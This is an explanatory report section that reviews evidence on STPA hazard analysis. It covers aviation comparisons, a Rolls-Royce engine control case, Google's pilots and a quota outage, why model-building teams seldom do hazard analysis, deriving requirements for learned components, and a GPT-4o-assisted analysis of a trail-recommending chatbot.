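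The engineers still do not know exactly what the model will be able to do by the end of the run, which is why Khlaaf and colleagues measured Codex first. The engineers can design containment for a more capable model than they expect and review the containment as training proceeds. In August 2026, OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold while it used smaller-scale training and evaluations to check its safeguards. This process alternates design and analysis, as the sepsis researchers recommended, and work stops at a definite point until someone has reviewed the evidence.

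A safety case for a training run can help protect other people's computers, but the developer cannot use it to determine how often a summary can acceptably omit an allergy. The hospital can set that limit, but usually only after training, and it has little influence over the developer. Under ISO/PAS 8800, a component team that misses a requirement has to tell the vehicle team, but a hospital that buys access to a general-purpose model may have only the model's documentation to rely on. Khlaaf and colleagues recommended that documentation for code-writing models state whether anyone had certified the system for safety-critical work, in which fields and on what evidence.

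## Studies of the method: what it finds, what it costs and who uses it

In the cases described so far, no second team analysed the same system independently, so nobody can tell how many hazards the first team missed. Aviation researchers have made some comparisons of this kind, and Google has described its own experience with STPA. Much less evidence comes from teams that train models, and most of it concerns why they seldom do hazard analysis.

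### Different techniques on the same system

*Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024), a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), summarises 60 published uses of STPA in aviation. Several compare STPA with older techniques. Thomas co-wrote the *STPA Handbook* and presented some of the comparisons. The summaries rarely give the number of analysts.

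In a comparison Thomas presented in 2020, separate teams of professionals used STPA, fault trees or FMEA to examine a cooling system, its automation and its operators. The real system had suffered catastrophic events that none of the analysts knew about. Only the analysts using STPA found the design flaws behind those events, including automation that behaved dangerously in some situations and faulty operator procedures.

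This is stronger evidence than most, because analysts who do not know the outcome cannot work backwards from it. But whoever chose the system presumably knew what had gone wrong with it. Leveson developed STPA to find dangerous interactions between people and automation, so it has an advantage on incidents of that kind. If a component failure, such as a corroded valve, had caused the incidents, the FMEA team might have done better.

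In Johnson's 2017 study for MIT and the US Air Force, two expert teams separately analysed an unmanned aircraft that detects and avoids other traffic, one using STPA and the other functional hazard assessment. Johnson considered nine ways several controllers can fail to coordinate. Functional hazard assessment did not cover five of them, which accounted for about 45% of the known hazardous scenarios. In the other four, it missed 55% of the scenarios that STPA had identified. If both percentages refer to the same list, functional hazard assessment found about a quarter of the scenarios (0.55 × 0.45).

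However, Johnson had extended STPA to deal with coordination, and at least part of the list came from STPA. Such a count can show only what the older technique missed.

A fairer comparison would count the hazards each team found and the hazards both found. Those three numbers also give a rough estimate of how many hazards both teams missed. Suppose one team finds 40 hazards, another finds 30, and 20 are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's hazards, so if it also found half of all the hazards, there are 60 in total. The teams found 50 between them, which leaves ten that neither found. The true number missed is probably higher, because a hazard that one team overlooks is often hard for the other to see. Thomas and Van Houdt do not give these three numbers for any of the comparisons they summarise.

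### Engine shutdowns that an earlier analysis had anticipated

The best evidence that STPA can find hazards before they cause an incident comes from Rolls-Royce. In 2014, Fletcher reported an STPA of an engine control system for a large aircraft. The system had already passed the standard safety assessment, independent reviews and two years of flight tests. According to Thomas and Van Houdt, the STPA found a potentially catastrophic scenario in which one cause could defeat several safeguards at once. It also found 30 other causes of unsafe behaviour, and the engineers had to make several late design changes.

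The FAA had approved control systems with the same purpose on other aircraft without an STPA. On two later occasions, such a system unexpectedly shut down both engines of an aircraft in service. Thomas compared these events with the 2014 analysis and found the same unsafe commands, missing requirements and gaps in the pilots' procedures. The changes made after the second event included new procedures and modified software, which he says matched the remedies the STPA had produced years earlier.

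Fletcher's analysis came before the events, so hindsight cannot have influenced it, although it may have influenced how Thomas matched the analysis to the events. The systems that failed were also only similar to the one Fletcher analysed. Even so, this comparison is a more demanding test of STPA than asking analysts whether they found it useful.

The analysis also came late. The engineers found the flaws after two years of flying and could still correct them, so the case is better evidence for the technique than for doing it early. The published summary does not give the cost of the late changes, so it is not possible to judge from it how much an earlier analysis would have saved.

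### What the regulators' specialists thought

Thomas and Van Houdt also organised their own evaluation. About 20 FAA specialists took part, along with others from NASA, the European and Brazilian regulators, and the UN's aviation agency. The participants learned STPA, applied it to real systems that had already been through the standard process, and compared their findings with actual safety events they had not known about. The report concludes that the participants found real flaws that professional teams had overlooked, but it doesn't state how many participants found each flaw.

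In a survey, all the participants agreed that STPA adds something to current practice. They had just spent the project learning it, and no comparison group spent the same time learning another technique. Most also believed that STPA would have caught the flaws in Boeing's 737 MAX more reliably than current methods. The project had included long discussions of those flaws, so they were judging with hindsight, and some respondents had not fully attended the discussions.

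It is hard to tell how widely companies use STPA, because they do not have to disclose it. The specialists said a company might keep quiet because telling the regulator about a problem that a new technique found, and the standard process would have missed, could delay certification and raise questions that its competitors do not face.

### Google's pilot and a missing warning

Google uses STPA to prevent outages and data loss in its services. *STPA at Google* (Falzone and Thomas, 2021) describes a pilot in which, according to Mylius, two engineers worked part-time for five months, or about five engineer-months if part-time meant half their hours. They found defects, and finding these at the start "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents".

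The company made this judgement itself and in retrospect, so the method may take more effort than it appears to. An engineer who already knows about an outage can recognise its cause among many defects much more easily than someone who has to decide in advance which defects to fix. Thomas's involvement also means that the pilot is not independent of the method's promoters.

Falzone and Treynor Sloss (2024) explain one of Google's outages in detail in *The Evolution of SRE at Google*, a USENIX article. A program called the quota rightsizer monitored how much computing capacity each service used and reduced the quota of any service that consistently used less than its quota. Reducing a quota below what the service needs is an unsafe control action.

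In 2021, the rightsizer received an incorrectly low figure for a critical service and, working as designed, calculated a new allowance that was far too small. The system held the change for several weeks to give people time to intervene, but nobody had set it up to notify anyone. The change took effect and caused a major outage.

Google's engineers had focused more on the rightsizer's calculation than on its input data. An analyst who drew the feedback as well as the commands would have had to ask where the usage figure came from and who received notice of a pending change. Falzone and Treynor Sloss do not make clear whether the analysis they describe came before or after the outage. They claim to have anticipated similar problems in many other systems and found hundreds of scenarios, but do not estimate how many would have led to an outage.

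*Mapping a Better Future with STPA* (Klein, 2025) announces a talk about Google's use of the method during design. According to the announcement, the method had prevented major incidents and, in one case, saved months of rework. The announcement gives no figures for the prevented incidents, which are hard to count.

### The hours and the expertise

The effort an analysis takes depends heavily on how much of the system it covers. Falzone and Treynor Sloss put it at "engineer-weeks" for each of Google's complex systems. *STPA for Program Management* (2025) reports a much smaller analysis, of a programme for selecting training material on generative AI. Two facilitators and the programme's owner each spent about an hour a week on it for four months, about 50 hours in total. The presentation describes the result as accurate but not exhaustive.

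Both accounts come from supporters of the method, and so does the most striking claim about its speed. Thomas and Van Houdt report that STPA identified relevant hazards six times as fast as standard techniques at the defence company L3Harris. The summary does not explain how the company decided which hazards were relevant, and a technique that lists hazards faster could also list more that nobody needs.

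Teams may find expertise harder to obtain than time. Thomas and Van Houdt advise every team to include a facilitator, who typically needs years of experience leading large STPA projects. Engineers who are proficient in another technique often need special training to change their approach. *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google* reports that Google's instructors found it very difficult in a two-day workshop to teach people to draw a useful control structure, and particularly to choose how much detail to include.

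The need for experts also complicates comparisons between techniques. If a leading specialist guides the STPA team but not the FMEA team, the difference in their results may be due to the specialist.

### Why teams that build models seldom do it

Aviation companies do hazard analysis because they cannot certify an aircraft without it, but most software teams have no such obligation. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (Hong, Timperley and Kästner, 2025) reviews the research on what keeps these teams from doing it voluntarily. It draws on two interview studies, *Exploring opportunities in usable hazard analysis processes for AI engineering* (Martelaro, Smith and Zilovic, 2022) and *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2023).

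Practitioners in these studies objected to the time and paperwork, which fit badly with constant experimentation and frequent releases. The work also tends to fall to software developers or the people who train the model, who usually have no background in safety engineering. Practitioners thought they would need more incentives, resources and support from managers to make hazard analysis routine.

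These objections also arise outside machine learning. L3Harris's managers were reluctant to adopt STPA because no government rule or guidance covered it, although its engineers saw the benefits. One FAA employee who had taken a class on the method commented that "the management is a big issue". A team that trains models has even less reason to expect a regulator to ask for the analysis.

Hong and colleagues report that researchers who apply FMEA or STPA to products with learned components generally find a wider range of hazards than in less structured reviews, and can use the techniques at any stage of development. Most of these studies discuss how a team might use a technique or apply it to a single case, and many still concentrate on the model and its development. The studies do not show whether an ordinary team under deadline pressure would get the same benefit.

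Teams can instead use a structured brainstorm or an impact assessment form, which takes less work. Hong and colleagues consider these methods effective for finding fairly obvious harms linked to a product's purpose. The methods are less suited to finding gaps between components, such as a safeguard that depends on someone reading a screen when nobody is responsible for doing so.

### From a system hazard to a model's requirements

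After finding the hazards, engineers still have to turn them into requirements for the learned component. Hawkins and Shahbeigi surveyed ways to do this and concluded that there has been little systematic work on deriving these requirements or tracing them back to the whole system. They do not count the available methods, but their discussion of traceability describes only two specific proposals, and they consider neither satisfactory.

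One proposal combines six modelling techniques, including STPA and safety cases, and uses a matrix to connect their elements. Its developers do not explain why the connected elements belong together. The other proposal replaces detailed software requirements with the training data, network design and training settings. Hawkins and Shahbeigi want more detail before judging whether it would work in practice.

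They consider "satisfaction arguments" more promising, which are written explanations of why meeting a lower requirement is enough to meet the one above it. For the warehouse vehicle, the team would have to explain why a network that misses a person between 6 and 4 metres away in at most one approach in a thousand still lets the vehicle stop in time. The argument would include the braking calculation and the evidence that the laser scanner fails independently. If someone later raised the vehicle's top speed, the team could see that 4 metres was no longer enough. The stop-sign example for road vehicles lacked such an argument.

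The survey also found that engineers have no agreed definition of robustness, and that measures such as the share of real objects detected do not translate directly into safety. Another gap is that AMLAS specifies what a team must demonstrate, but not how to write a good requirement or judge whether one is sufficient.

The labels in the data may be too inconsistent to test a strict requirement. In an experiment that Hawkins and Shahbeigi describe, people labelled the same web pages twice, four weeks apart, and agreed with their own earlier labels only 81% of the time on average. Photographs of people are probably easier to label than web pages, but if two labellers disagree about whether a pair of legs behind a pallet counts as a person, the measured miss rate depends partly on who labelled the data. A definition based on the hazard, such as "any visible part of a human body", would remove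 some of the disagreement.

### Language models as analysts' assistants

If the main obstacles are time and expertise, a language model might help with both. Hong and colleagues tested this by having GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, assist with an STPA of a chatbot that recommends walking trails. The chatbot had access to a trail database and almost no safeguards of its own.

The analysis started with 20 groups of stakeholders, including local businesses and the organisations that manage the trails. From these, Hong and colleagues obtained 145 losses and 1,159 hazards. The model analysed all the losses in a few minutes for less than two dollars. The researchers then used it to merge similar hazards, which reduced the list to 50, while a person supervised how finely the hazards were divided.

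Some of the 50 entries are useful. One is that the application recommends trails in ecologically sensitive areas or during hazardous conditions. The researchers say they would not have anticipated this without a systematic analysis. Other entries, such as "System lacks a centralized dashboard", describe missing remedies instead of hazards.

Hong and colleagues then designed safeguards for three of the hazards: poor personalisation, the missing dashboard, and users' inability to withdraw consent. They designed none for sending walkers out in dangerous conditions, the hazard most likely to kill someone, because they wanted to show that the method works for everyday software and a broad range of harms. A safety team would have needed to rank the hazards by severity first, a step that Hong and colleagues leave to human judgement.

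The later steps produced a more convincing result. When they examined the new dashboard as part of the control structure, they realised that nothing ensured anyone would check it regularly or keep responding after many false alarms. They added automatic alerts, a process for reducing false alarms and a person to check each month that the operator was doing the job. Uber recorded its test drivers but neglected the recordings, which shows that this weakness is realistic.

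The low price of generating the list doesn't include the time needed to review it. At one minute per hazard, reviewing all 1,159 would take about 19 hours. The model also suggested 10 to 15 safeguards per hazard, so a team that wanted them for all 50 would have 500 to 750 more suggestions to review. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the analysis can quickly become unmanageable, and warn that developers without safety training may do it superficially.

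They did not measure how many of the hazards the model listed were wrong or how many real ones it missed. They had no independent expert analysis of the application to compare with, and one example would not establish an error rate anyway. Newer models would probably produce better lists, but the number of entries is not a good measure of quality for any model.

Famous accidents would make a poor test. If researchers asked a current model to analyse Uber's test car, it might list a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk because its training data included reports of the Tempe crash. A better test would use systems whose incidents are not public, as Thomas's comparison on the cooling system did. Researchers could give the same description to a model, to experts and to experts assisted by the model, then count the hazards each found, the entries reviewers rejected and the hours of review.

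### The missing comparison

None of these studies compares projects that analysed their hazards before training with projects that did so afterwards. Most of the technical comparisons involve aircraft systems with no learned component, and in the Rolls-Royce case the analysts examined a finished design. The studies provide some evidence that a systematic analysis finds hazards that other methods miss, but they can't show how much a team loses by leaving the analysis until after training.

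Mylius relies on the usual argument that late fixes cost more. That may be true for a misplaced camera or a missing second sensor, but it is less certain for a model that is cheap to retrain, such as the AI Clinician.

Comparing existing projects that analysed hazards early with those that did so late would be misleading, because a company that analyses hazards early is probably more careful in other ways too. Researchers would have to assign projects to early or late analysis at random, and few companies would let them. Suppose that 30% of projects with late analysis end up with a serious uncontrolled hazard, against 15% of those with early analysis. A trial would need about 120 projects in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level.

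A smaller study could have two teams analyse the same project, one from the initial concept and the other after training. Independent reviewers would compare the hazards each team found and estimate what each remedy would cost at the stage when the hazard was found. This would show whether early analysis finds different hazards and makes them cheaper to remove, though it would not measure accidents.

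Mylius has proposed a less ambitious study for AI companies, in which one or two people would apply STPA to a single threat, record their hours, and compare their findings with the risks the company had already identified. To learn about timing, the company would also have to record whether each new hazard was found early enough to change the training data or the design.
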